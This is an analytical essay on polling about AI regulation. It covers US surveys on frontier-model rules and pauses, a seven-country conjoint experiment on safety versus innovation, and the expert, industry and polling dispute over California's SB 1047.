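Support for the data centre ban fell by 19 points when the question offered safeguards, but two thirds of it remained. Support for the ban on more powerful AI fell further, from 63% to 21%, when guardrails became available. Many people apparently object to the data centre itself, perhaps because of its noise or demand for electricity, which rules on the models inside would not reduce. The institute's conclusion that voters most clearly oppose data centres without rules is therefore true of only some voters. The safeguards in the data centre question also included job protections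 such as retraining, so the 19-point fall does not measure the appeal of safety rules for frontier models alone.

The same effect helps to explain why polls seem to disagree about a pause. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Verasight, a polling company that does not campaign on AI, reports a similar figure in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025). It found 67% in favour of a temporary pause on systems that outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place, and 16% against. Verasight's question attributed the idea to "some experts" and gave no argument against it. Respondents could support or oppose the pause, but could not choose a milder rule instead. By contrast, only about a fifth of likely voters picked a ban when the alternative was guardrails.

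### How the sponsors presented their results

Both sponsors wrote their own questions, and both had a reason to want large majorities. The AI Policy Institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 and says the results matched closely. This is good evidence that its web panel resembles YouGov's, but because the wording was identical, it isn't evidence that the wording was neutral.

The institute's summary is more one-sided than its data. *The AI Safety Majority* claims in a heading that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans. But in the full results, 62% of Republicans preferred required review, 61% preferred government-led standards and 49% supported shared safety standards with other countries. The report also calls an 11-point difference on export controls the widest partisan gap in the study, but 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferred a ban to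 no regulation. That 17-point gap is too large to dismiss as sampling error, even in groups of this size.

The errors don't reverse any result, since most Republicans still chose oversight in all eight questions, but anyone who read only the headings would think the parties were closer than they were. The institute deserves credit for publishing the figures that reveal the errors, and for warning that the 63% who preferred a ban were mostly rejecting the unregulated alternative.

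### Surveys by other organisations

Pollsters with different interests have found majorities of a similar size, though usually on different questions.

A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly conduct Fox News polls of registered voters. They draw names at random from a national voter file rather than relying on web-panel volunteers, and conduct most interviews by telephone. In December 2025, eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage risks, while two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In May 2026, 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Fox News, 2026). Voters also wanted regulation to put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, by 80% to 19%.

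The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, commissioned a Gallup survey on AI. According to a memo by the consumer group Public Citizen (2026), 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Supporters of light-touch regulation cannot easily attribute these answers to wording chosen by a safety group. But both pollsters asked about AI in general, and respondents could want the public protected through rules on hiring or medical software.

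RAND surveyed 2,000 adults through its American Life Panel in March and April 2025 (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). Respondents rated how important it is that a responsible body monitor and oversee "the most capable AI systems", which the question defined as those that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78% gave a rating of six or more, including 48% who gave a ten.

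Respondents could rate something as important without having to give anything up, and a six is barely above the middle of the scale. The question also gave a non-profit organisation as an example of a responsible body, so someone could answer ten while wanting voluntary inspections and no new law.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that, in a June 2026 poll of 1,690 adults, 89% would require companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems. The same share would require independent review before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. Support varied little by party, with 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans favoring independent review.

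These are the highest figures for special rules in any of the polls, but support and opposition add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say they were unsure. On other questions in the same survey that offered that option, about a third chose it. If a third also had no real opinion on independent review, most of them probably chose "support", the easier answer. The 53% who strongly supported review are a safer measure of firm opinion.

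The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation deals with weak opinions differently, by informing people before it asks for their views. Its staff write a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, and experts from both sides check them. Respondents judge how convincing each argument is before giving their own view. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on 1,202 adults who went through this process in July and August 2025.

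Each argument against regulation, including that caution would hurt innovation, convinced between 59% and 69% of respondents, while each argument in favour convinced between 77% and 84%. At least 36% must therefore have found both arguments in any opposing pair convincing (59 + 77 − 100). After considering these arguments, 79% supported making AI programs pass a government test before use, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. So most people seem to support approval in advance even when they have heard the case against it.

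However, the test would apply to programs that make important decisions in areas such as health care, banking, hiring and criminal justice. It would check them for bias, breaches of regulations and security flaws. The result therefore supports strict use-based regulation, an approach that the 2023 frontier proposal treats as insufficient by itself.

Some polls find smaller majorities. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI. Less than two months later, Verasight published a survey in which 91% of registered voters wanted at least some regulation. Its respondents could choose "some", an option that suits people who want only a little regulation.

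### AI compared with drugs, guns and technology

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans whether they want more or less regulation of about 40 industries. AI rose to the top of the list in September 2024, when YouGov (2024) found that the share wanting more regulation of AI had grown by 15 points since February 2023. That share was 72% in 2024, according to Public Citizen's memo, and 71% in August 2025, according to YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025), so support had stopped rising.

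| Industry, August 2025 | Much more regulated | Somewhat more regulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 50% | 21% | 71% |
| Pharmaceutical | 38% | 31% | 69% |
| Social media | 33% | 28% | 61% |
| Technology | 23% | 37% | 60% |
| Firearms | 43% | 13% | 56% |
| Airlines | 26% | 30% | 56% |
| Internet services | 21% | 27% | 48% |
| Consumer electronics | 9% | 28% | 37% |

Each person rated a random half of the industries. Only 512 people rated AI, so the margin of error is about ±6 points after weighting. This makes the totals for AI and pharmaceuticals indistinguishable, but the 12-point difference in support for "much more" regulation is probably real. AI also divided the parties far less than firearms did. For AI, 55% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans wanted "much more" regulation, compared with 77% and 10% for firearms.

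Twice as many people wanted much more regulation of AI as wanted much more regulation of technology in general. This is good evidence that Americans want AI treated differently from other technologies, but it does not show whether they want frontier models treated differently from other AI.

YouGov also measured whether people wanted more or less regulation of each industry than it has now, and industries are already regulated to different degrees. Drug companies, for example, already need approval for every product. Someone who wants slightly more regulation of drugs and much more regulation of AI could still want drugs to be more tightly regulated than AI.

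Verasight instead asked 2,840 registered voters how much regulation they wanted. *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that 57% wanted "significant" regulation of AI, a larger share than for social media, casinos or stock trading but a smaller one than for pharmaceutical companies. Together, the two surveys fit the view that rules on AI should come closer to those on medicines without necessarily matching them. However, neither pollster explained what the rules on medicines involve, and many respondents may not know.

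In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Monmouth University (2023) asked 805 adults whether a federal agency should regulate the use of AI "similar to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices". It found 55% in favour and 41% opposed, with support from 70% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, noted that Monmouth had defined AI partly as computers "being able to think for themselves", which may have made people more negative. Respondents had also just answered questions about armed drones and robotic nurses.

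That September, VPA (2023), a policy programme at Vanderbilt University, asked about a federal agency to regulate AI without mentioning the FDA. Support was 62% overall and 54% among Republicans. The overall difference of seven points is only just larger than the combined margin of error, but the 18-point difference among Republicans is harder to attribute to chance. Some of it may reflect eight more months of news about AI, or the different ways the pollsters reached people. The comparison to the FDA could also have lowered Republican support, because the FDA can keep a product off the market and an unspecified agency might do much less.

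In June 2026, 64% of the Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred a review like that for new drugs to light-touch oversight. The 28-point difference from Monmouth's poll doesn't show that support rose by that much, because the questions differed. Unlike Monmouth's, the institute's question didn't mention an agency, and it described light-touch oversight as relying mostly on companies to test their own models, with the government stepping in mainly after problems occur.

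Young adults appear to have moved in the other direction. In Monmouth's poll, 76% of those under 35 supported an agency like the FDA, compared with just under half of older people. In 2026, young voters were less supportive than older voters on several similar questions. For example, 50% of those aged 18 to 34 in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted mandatory review, compared with 65% of all voters.

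### Disagreement over who should regulate

Agreement largely ends when pollsters ask who should be in charge. The answers also change a good deal with the verb in the question.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI? | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11%, about 10% no regulation |
| Verasight, published April 2026 | Who should be primarily responsible for AI safety? | Companies 43%, government 28%, independent body 26% |
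| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Who should lead on safety standards for the most advanced models? | Government 62%, companies 24% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Who should have the final say when government and companies disagree over safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |

The industry came first in the Fox News poll partly because the poll split government into three answers. The states, Congress and the president together had 61%. The 43% who held companies "primarily responsible" in Verasight's voter survey were not necessarily endorsing self-regulation either, since voters can hold companies responsible and still want the government to oversee them. When Fox News let voters rate each body separately in May 2026, 54% assigned a great deal of responsibility to the tech industry and 51% to the federal government.

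When polls ask who should have authority over AI, more people choose the government than the companies, but many are undecided. Few trust the industry to write its own rules. In Verasight's June survey, 43% thought the regulations AI companies had proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. Andreessen and Vance expressed the same suspicion about incumbents, but most of the public draws a different conclusion from it.

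Trust in the government to regulate AI also seems to depend partly on who is in power. In 2024, Republicans were more doubtful than Democrats about its ability to do so. By February 2026, after the White House had changed hands, Democrats were more doubtful, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). A Democrat might support a federal power to block dangerous models and still not want the Trump administration to use it.

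Some people would rather involve scientists or other countries. The Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the path of advanced AI, and international scientific organisations came first, narrowly ahead of national government agencies. In the RAND survey, the most common single answer on whom to trust was "none of the above", followed by partnerships, either multinational or between government and business. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean distrust of every body on the list. Their question asked who should "manage and operate" advanced AI rather than who should oversee it, and a person might trust a private company to run a model and a public agency to inspect it.

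International cooperation divides people once pollsters mention its drawbacks or offer an alternative. In the RAND survey, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, and people who worried more about Chinese leadership were more likely to trust the American government or private firms. In a Fox News poll, 51% of voters favoured coordinating with other countries on regulation and 49% favoured acting independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence. The AI Policy Institute found that 55% supported shared safety standards for advanced AI, 26% opposed them and 19% were unsure.

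### Special rules or rules on uses

These polls show that most Americans, in both parties, would accept legal duties on frontier developers, including tests before release. Support persists when pollsters mention red tape or slower innovation, and polls by organisations with no stake in AI safety find it too. An elected official who opposes any such duty probably disagrees with most Americans, even allowing for leading questions and weakly held opinions.

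These polls do not establish that people would single out frontier models if they had other options. Large majorities also support regulating AI according to its use. If the 79% who wanted tests for decision-making programs and the 71% who wanted tests for the most powerful systems came from the same population, at least half of it would want both. Those people may favour testing AI in general. Special rules for frontier models would leave out most models, and none of these pollsters asked whether a smaller developer's model should be exempt from the tests.

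A split-sample experiment could help show whether the words "most advanced" affect support. It would ask half the respondents about a duty to test "the most advanced AI models" and the other half about a duty to test "all AI models". A poll the size of the AI Policy Institute's would be too small to detect a modest effect, because with support near 70%, and allowing for weighting, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves would be around eight points.

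A question offering a direct choice between regulatory approaches would be harder to write but more useful. After reading what each approach would miss, respondents could choose rules for frontier developers, rules for uses such as lending and medicine, both, or neither.

Pollsters have also done little to test how people weigh the downsides of special rules. They warned respondents that regulation might slow innovation, but never said by how much or who would lose out. Someone who supports safety review in general might object to waiting an extra year for a model that helps doctors diagnose cancer, or might think the wait worthwhile. The FDA faces the same choice with every drug application.

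## A seven-country experiment on the kind of AI rules people choose

Most pollsters ask about one policy at a time, so respondents can favour both safety and innovation. In a conjoint experiment, they must choose between packages of policies. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report one they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Overall, respondents clearly preferred rules that put safety first. They cared much less about who writes the rules or whether the rules are international.

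### What a respondent saw

The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people from its online panels in each country. Participants first used a seven-point scale, on which 4 was neutral, to rate how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. The national averages ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China.

Respondents then read short descriptions of AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each one mentioned benefits and risks, such as higher productivity and lost jobs. After each description came three pairs of proposals like this one:

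| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, picked one from each pair and rated both. The proposals' features varied at random, so two proposals might have the same aim but different authors. Respondents made about 128,000 choices in total.

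Every proposal was a regulation, so a person who thinks existing law is enough could rate both proposals low but still had to pick one. The labels may also have slightly favored safety, since "AI harms" suggests a danger while "innovation" doesn't suggest a specific benefit. Lundgren and Tallberg wrote the balanced descriptions partly to offset this.

### What a 12-point gap means

Respondents chose about 56% of the proposals that put safety first and 44% of those that put innovation first, a gap of 12.5 points. They also favored government over firms and international over national rules, but each of those gaps was 2.9 points (about 51.5% to 48.5%), roughly a quarter as large.

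These figures understate how often people preferred safety when they had to choose. Three features with two options each make eight possible proposals, and the survey never paired a proposal with its twin. Of the seven it could face, three had the same aim. In those pairs a safety proposal could beat only another safety proposal, which fixes the win rate at 50%. If s is the share that safety won in the other four sevenths, then:

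(3/7 × 50%) + (4/7 × s) = 56.25%

This gives an s of about 61%, so people chose safety over innovation in about 61% of direct comparisons between the two. The same correction gives a split of about 52.5% to 47.5% on each of the other features.

The 61% is a share of choices, not of people, so it could mean that everyone leans slightly towards safety, or that 22% always choose it while the rest ignore the aim. Many of the choices were probably not firmly held, because respondents picked the first proposal 56% of the time. The order was unrelated to the content, so it did not bias the results, but it influenced choices about half as much as the aim did when the proposals had different aims. About four in ten respondents failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them made the preferences only slightly stronger.

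The preference for government is the least reliable of the overall results. The published estimates imply that it was only about half a point in a respondent's first three comparisons and three to four points larger after that. The preference for safety did not change in this way.

The ratings were also close together. By the published estimates, the most popular package (safety, government, international) averaged about 4.8 out of 7 and the least popular (innovation, firms, national) about 4.5, so on average people mildly supported even the package they liked least.

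### Differences between countries

The table gives each gap in percentage points. A minus sign means respondents preferred the opposite, and "n.s." means the result is not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
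| United States | 17 | 3 | 0 (n.s.) |
| South Africa | 14 | −3 (n.s.) | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3 (n.s.) | 2 (n.s.) | 5 |
| China | 1 (n.s.) | 10 | −4 |

The result on safety is less precise in India than in China, though the two look similar. India's panel had few people with little education, so the researchers gave some of them up to 17 times the average weight. By the usual approximation, this weighting makes the 2,060 Indian interviews about as precise as a simple random sample of 310. The true gap in India could plausibly be as large as six points. China's sample needed little weighting, and its gap is probably below three points. Without weights, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both countries.

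Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any other country that AI requires regulation, and they were also the most likely to see AI as an opportunity. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may value growth from technology more highly, and that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to self-regulation because their governments are less well equipped to regulate AI. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test either.

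Neither the Chinese nor the American public preferred shared rules, possibly because their countries have the most to lose from such rules if they lead the field. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, while Americans were evenly split.

The type of use also mattered. Overall, respondents had no clear preference between government and firms for workplace rules, but they favoured government for policing and warfare. They preferred international rules most strongly for warfare, by five points compared with about two for the other uses. Safety led by 12 to 14 points in all three uses.

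An earlier conjoint experiment in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China tested how people weigh banning AI systems against economic concerns. It also found considerable differences between countries, according to the abstract on The Living Library.

People can want safety first without being gloomy about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI.

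### Who puts safety first

People preferred safety more strongly if they saw AI as a risk rather than an opportunity, thought its consequences were unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. These links do not prove that a frightening news story would change what a person wants from regulation, though Lundgren and Tallberg expect preferences to shift as people gain experience with AI.

Left-right ideology made little difference. The researchers had predicted that people on the left would favour government over firms more strongly, but found only limited support for this. NatCen (2025), the British social research organisation, however, cites earlier work in which political orientation strongly predicted attitudes to new technology and its regulation. Both findings can be right, because Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology by views on income equality, public ownership and welfare,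 and pooled seven countries where "left" means different things. Voters can also follow their party's leaders on AI regardless of their own views on income equality.

The researchers also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who were highly educated, had high incomes and held managerial or professional jobs, with 6,446 who met none of these criteria. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. If officials and executives resemble this group, they may underestimate how much other people want safety to come first.

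This comparison was exploratory, and country differences may explain part of it. People with high incomes made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample, compared with about 13% in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The elite group may therefore include many people from India and China, the two countries where the preference for safety was weakest. The published comparison does not appear to adjust for this.

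### Is American policy out of line with public opinion?

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which they describe as innovation-first, market-led and national, is the "least consistent with public preferences, including among US respondents". Their estimates for the United States show which part of that approach is unpopular. Adding up the effects of the three features gives the chance that an American would choose each package over a random alternative:

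| Package | Chance that an American chooses it |
|---|---|
| Innovation, firms, national (closest to US policy, in the researchers' view) | 40% |
| Safety, firms, national | 57% |
| Safety, government, national | 60% |
| Safety, government, international | 60% |

Changing only the aim closes most of the gap. The evidence therefore supports the claim well on safety, weakly on the role of firms, and not at all on national rules, about which Americans had no clear preference.

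The researchers' description of American policy is also too simple. They cite a 2025 executive order but leave out state laws. California's SB 53 is not national, but it comes fairly close to the second package because it aims at safety and lets developers write their own frameworks.

Voters also favor safety when polls ask them directly. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025) found that in March 2025, 62% of American voters wanted strict rules to make AI safe and fair even if these slowed innovation, while 20% preferred fewer rules. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September 2026 poll of likely voters, found that 76% put safety first and 12% put innovation first. Most respondents (55%) thought President Trump put innovation first, and 13% thought he put safety first.

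But the experiment did not mention the risk of falling behind another country, the usual argument for the American approach. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. It also reports that more Americans wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Many Americans seem to share the administration's goal of staying ahead but want it to restrict AI more.

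### From uses of AI to powerful models

The experiment did not cover frontier models, which is its main limitation for the debate on frontier AI. Its introduction listed self-driving cars, medical data and automated factories as examples of AI, and its three subjects were all uses of AI. The results are therefore as consistent with support for use-based regulation as with support for special rules for frontier models. A fourth feature that varied whether a proposal covered all AI, particular uses or only the most powerful models could have distinguished between the two.

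Between September 13 and 15, 2026, the polling firm Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Canada and the United States) about pausing the development of more powerful AI. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 45% and 51% in each country thought AI was already good enough and wanted a pause to reduce the risks. Between 31% and 40% wanted development to continue for its benefits. Support for a pause was highest in the United Kingdom and lowest in Germany, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

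Only the British figure exceeds 50% (50.8%, with a margin of error of ±2.2 points), though Digi24 describes the result as a majority for a pause. The pause option also combined two opinions, since a person can want a pause without thinking that today's AI is good enough. Still, respondents were given a reason for each side, and more of them chose the pause in every country.

The poll also asked whether people would accept falling behind other countries if that made AI safer. In the United Kingdom, 53% would, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026). Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, replied that people's fear of AI exceeded their experience with it, because a third of respondents had never or hardly ever used it. He has a point, since people who rarely use a product will know more about the warnings than the benefits. But in Lundgren and Tallberg's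 data, people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI supported regulation more than others did, so ignorance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A British poll by Opinium later that month included both a pause and a stop as options. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and 18% wanted to stop it altogether. The poll also found that 69% wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less. Both September polls followed weeks of public warnings by industry insiders, so they may have measured a temporary peak in concern.

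British opinion was cautious well before then. In January 2025, YouGov polled the British public for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73% favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence, 71% supported a licensing regime (the strictest option in the 2023 frontier proposal) and 74% would make the government's AI Safety Institute a regulator. YouGov found that in seven EU countries surveyed the same year, majorities of 55% to 73% thought effective regulation was more important than encouraging AI's development, though that question covered AI in general.

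British support for a regulator looks much larger in direct polls than in the experiment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. When Lundgren and Tallberg's British respondents had to choose between rules developed by government and rules developed by firms, they chose government rules by only about 55% to 45%. Offering firms as the alternative explains some of the difference, but the experiment also asked about developing rules, while the poll asked about enforcing them.

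## California's SB 1047: one bill that divided the experts

Respondents in these surveys judged short descriptions of policies, most of which had not been drafted as legal text. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a detailed bill that set special rules for frontier AI, and some of the best-known AI researchers took opposite sides on it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, and signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later.

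### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model counted as the developer of the new version if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds, and the dollar thresholds would have risen with inflation.

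The cost test would have excluded many models. At $70 million per 10^26 operations, the price used earlier for the hypothetical Models A and B, a model would have needed about 1.43 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million. Models A and B both exceed 10^26 operations when later training is counted, but neither would have cost that much. If the price of computing halved, a model would need twice as many operations to reach $100 million. The American Prospect reported in August 2024 that $100 million was more than the estimated training cost of any known model.

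The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little oversight, if its actions would be a serious crime when committed by a human. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

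Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, build the ability to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a safety plan, with redactions if necessary. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

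The bill would have required the developer to hire an outside auditor each year and send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior executive. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill would also have required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and it would have protected employees from retaliation for reporting dangers to the state.

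The bill would not have required a regulator to approve models, but it would have let the attorney general sue developers for violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. For a model with $100 million in training compute, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

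### How the bill changed

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One version, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and had an alternative test for other models. A version from April required a "positive safety determination" before training began, according to an industry coalition's letter published by the software trade association SIIA (2024).

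Legislators later added the dollar thresholds and removed the threat of prosecution for perjury. They also limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", which Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes as a response to the open-source community. They replaced a planned Frontier Model Division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which had one seat for the open-source community and one for industry. The board would have approved rules on thresholds and audits, not individual models.

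The frontier developer Anthropic had asked for several changes, including no enforcement before a catastrophe. The final bill partly accommodated the company by tying the largest fines to actual harm or an imminent threat. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

### Where the experts disagreed

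Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill in a joint letter on August 7, 2024 (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). The day before, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had opposed it in Fortune (*‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*, 2024). Bengio replied to her in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), which Wiener's office helped arrange. Andrew Ng argued against the bill in TIME (*The Problem With California’s AI Bill*, 2024), and Yann LeCun did so on X (Fortune, 2024).

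| Expert | Position | In their own words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell | For | "a remarkably light-touch piece of legislation" | Bengio and colleagues |
| Yoshua Bengio | For | "We cannot let corporations grade their own homework" | Bengio |
| Fei-Fei Li | Against | "will harm our budding AI ecosystem" | Li |
| Andrew Ng | Against | "the fundamental mistake of regulating a general purpose technology rather than applications" | TIME |
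| Yann LeCun | Against | "would essentially kill open source AI" | Fortune |

The experts disagreed first about the size of the risk. The letter's signatories thought catastrophic harm was likely enough to justify safety testing and might come within years instead of decades. Ng called such harms hypothetical and wanted more research before legislation. Li objected that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. The Los Angeles Times (2024) answered in an editorial that good laws on present misuse do not remove the need to prevent future harm. That seems right, since California's legislature passed both kinds of law that year.

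The letter also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But companies would still have a reason to object, because they would have to pay for auditors and lawyers even if the danger were imaginary.

Li feared that programmers would stop building on downloaded models if the original developer could switch them off. Bengio pointed out that the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. The critics had a better argument that the bill might deter companies from releasing open models at all, because a developer had to consider what others might do with modified copies. Ng also valued open models for safety research, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

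Bengio accepted that compliance would be demanding for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He cited an open model that nobody could withdraw, even though people were violating its terms of use by generating child sexual abuse material with it on a massive scale. He and the critics therefore disagreed more about whether losing some open releases would be bad than about whether the bill might prevent them.

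Ng and Li both argued that developers cannot foresee every use of a model. Ng compared them to a pencil maker, who cannot guarantee that nobody will use the pencils to write illegal speech. But the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. A court would have considered, among other things, how a developer's safety plan compared with its peers' plans. The concern still has some force, because no court had yet decided what reasonable care means for a frontier model. Brookings (2024) noted that potential misrepresentations of the bill's text had caused some of the dispute.

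Ng's complaint that the bill was confusing has some basis. The bill defines a modified copy of a model to include one fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this definition leaves out a copy whose safeguards someone has fine-tuned away for a few thousand dollars, although the safety plan was supposed to address such changes. Legislators probably meant to include all fine-tuning below the threshold.

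The last disagreement was over whether to regulate models or their uses. Ng, who had already compared AI with electric motors on this question, praised a Senate bill on deepfake pornography and federal action against fake product reviews. SB 1047's supporters compared AI with aircraft and medicines, and complained that sandwich shops faced more regulation than potentially catastrophic AI systems.

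The two sides also agreed on a good deal. Li wrote that she was "not anti-AI governance" and called legislation critical. Bengio described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source and agreed with her call for a "moonshot mentality" in AI research. She wanted uniform rules, and he would have preferred federal ones but thought Congress was gridlocked. Nobody in this exchange asked for licences, and the letter's signatories cited the bill's lack of a licensing regime as a point in its favour.

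### Companies and members of Congress

Ng suspected that companies with closed models had lobbied for regulation to hold back their free competitors, but some of those companies also opposed SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) formally opposed the bill on August 21. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that rules on frontier models should come from the federal government, not a patchwork of states. Google, Meta and Microsoft also sent legislators long letters. The Markup (2024) observed that the companies had said little about whistleblower protections and that opponents focused on the cost of testing, especially for start-ups.

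OpenAI also warned that the bill could drive companies out of California. Moving would not have helped them much, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that the idea of companies leaving was nonsense.

After the August amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but stopped just short of endorsing it. Elon Musk, who owned a frontier developer, supported the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that a group of employees at leading AI companies also supported it, calling it "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test their most powerful models for severe harms. A company's official position is therefore an unreliable guide to what its researchers think.

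Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom on August 15 to veto the bill, in a letter organised by Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, publicly opposed the bill the next day. In a second letter, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) said the amendments had added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems" in the bill's basic design.

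Lofgren and two other signatories received $4.2 million in career donations from technology companies, their employees and AI investors, according to The American Prospect. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley, where a politician would receive such donations anyway, so the figure does not show that money changed their position. Their opposition shows that the dispute did not follow party lines.

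### The rival polls

Newsom could read polls that found wide support for the bill among Californians and one that found opposition. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran several, including *SB 1047 Survey* (AIPI, 2024) in July and *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* (AIPI) in early August. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision, which Rosenblatt (2024) summarised in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. In September, AIPI wrote a poll with Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill, and published it as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

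| Poll in 2024 | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 9 | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm without "appropriate precautions"; cyberattacks and bioweapons as reasons for, lost innovation and red tape as reasons against | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, August 4–5 | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm | 65% | 25% |
| Rosenblatt, August 9–12 | A new state agency, fines of "tens of millions of dollars" for "small startup companies", and jobs leaving California | 28% | 46% |
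| AIPI with Ball, September 13–14 | Safety protocols, audits, a new board and lawsuits; harm to open-source AI as a reason against, cyberattacks and bioweapons as reasons for | 62% | 25% |
| The same poll, later question | Arguments again, with the names of supporters and critics | 48% | 33% |

The clearest comparison is between the two August polls. Each pollster interviewed about 1,000 Californians online, within nine days of each other and before the bill's last amendments. Support differed by 37 points, though the combined margin of error was about six. People can't have changed their minds that much in so little time, so most of the gap must come from the questions.

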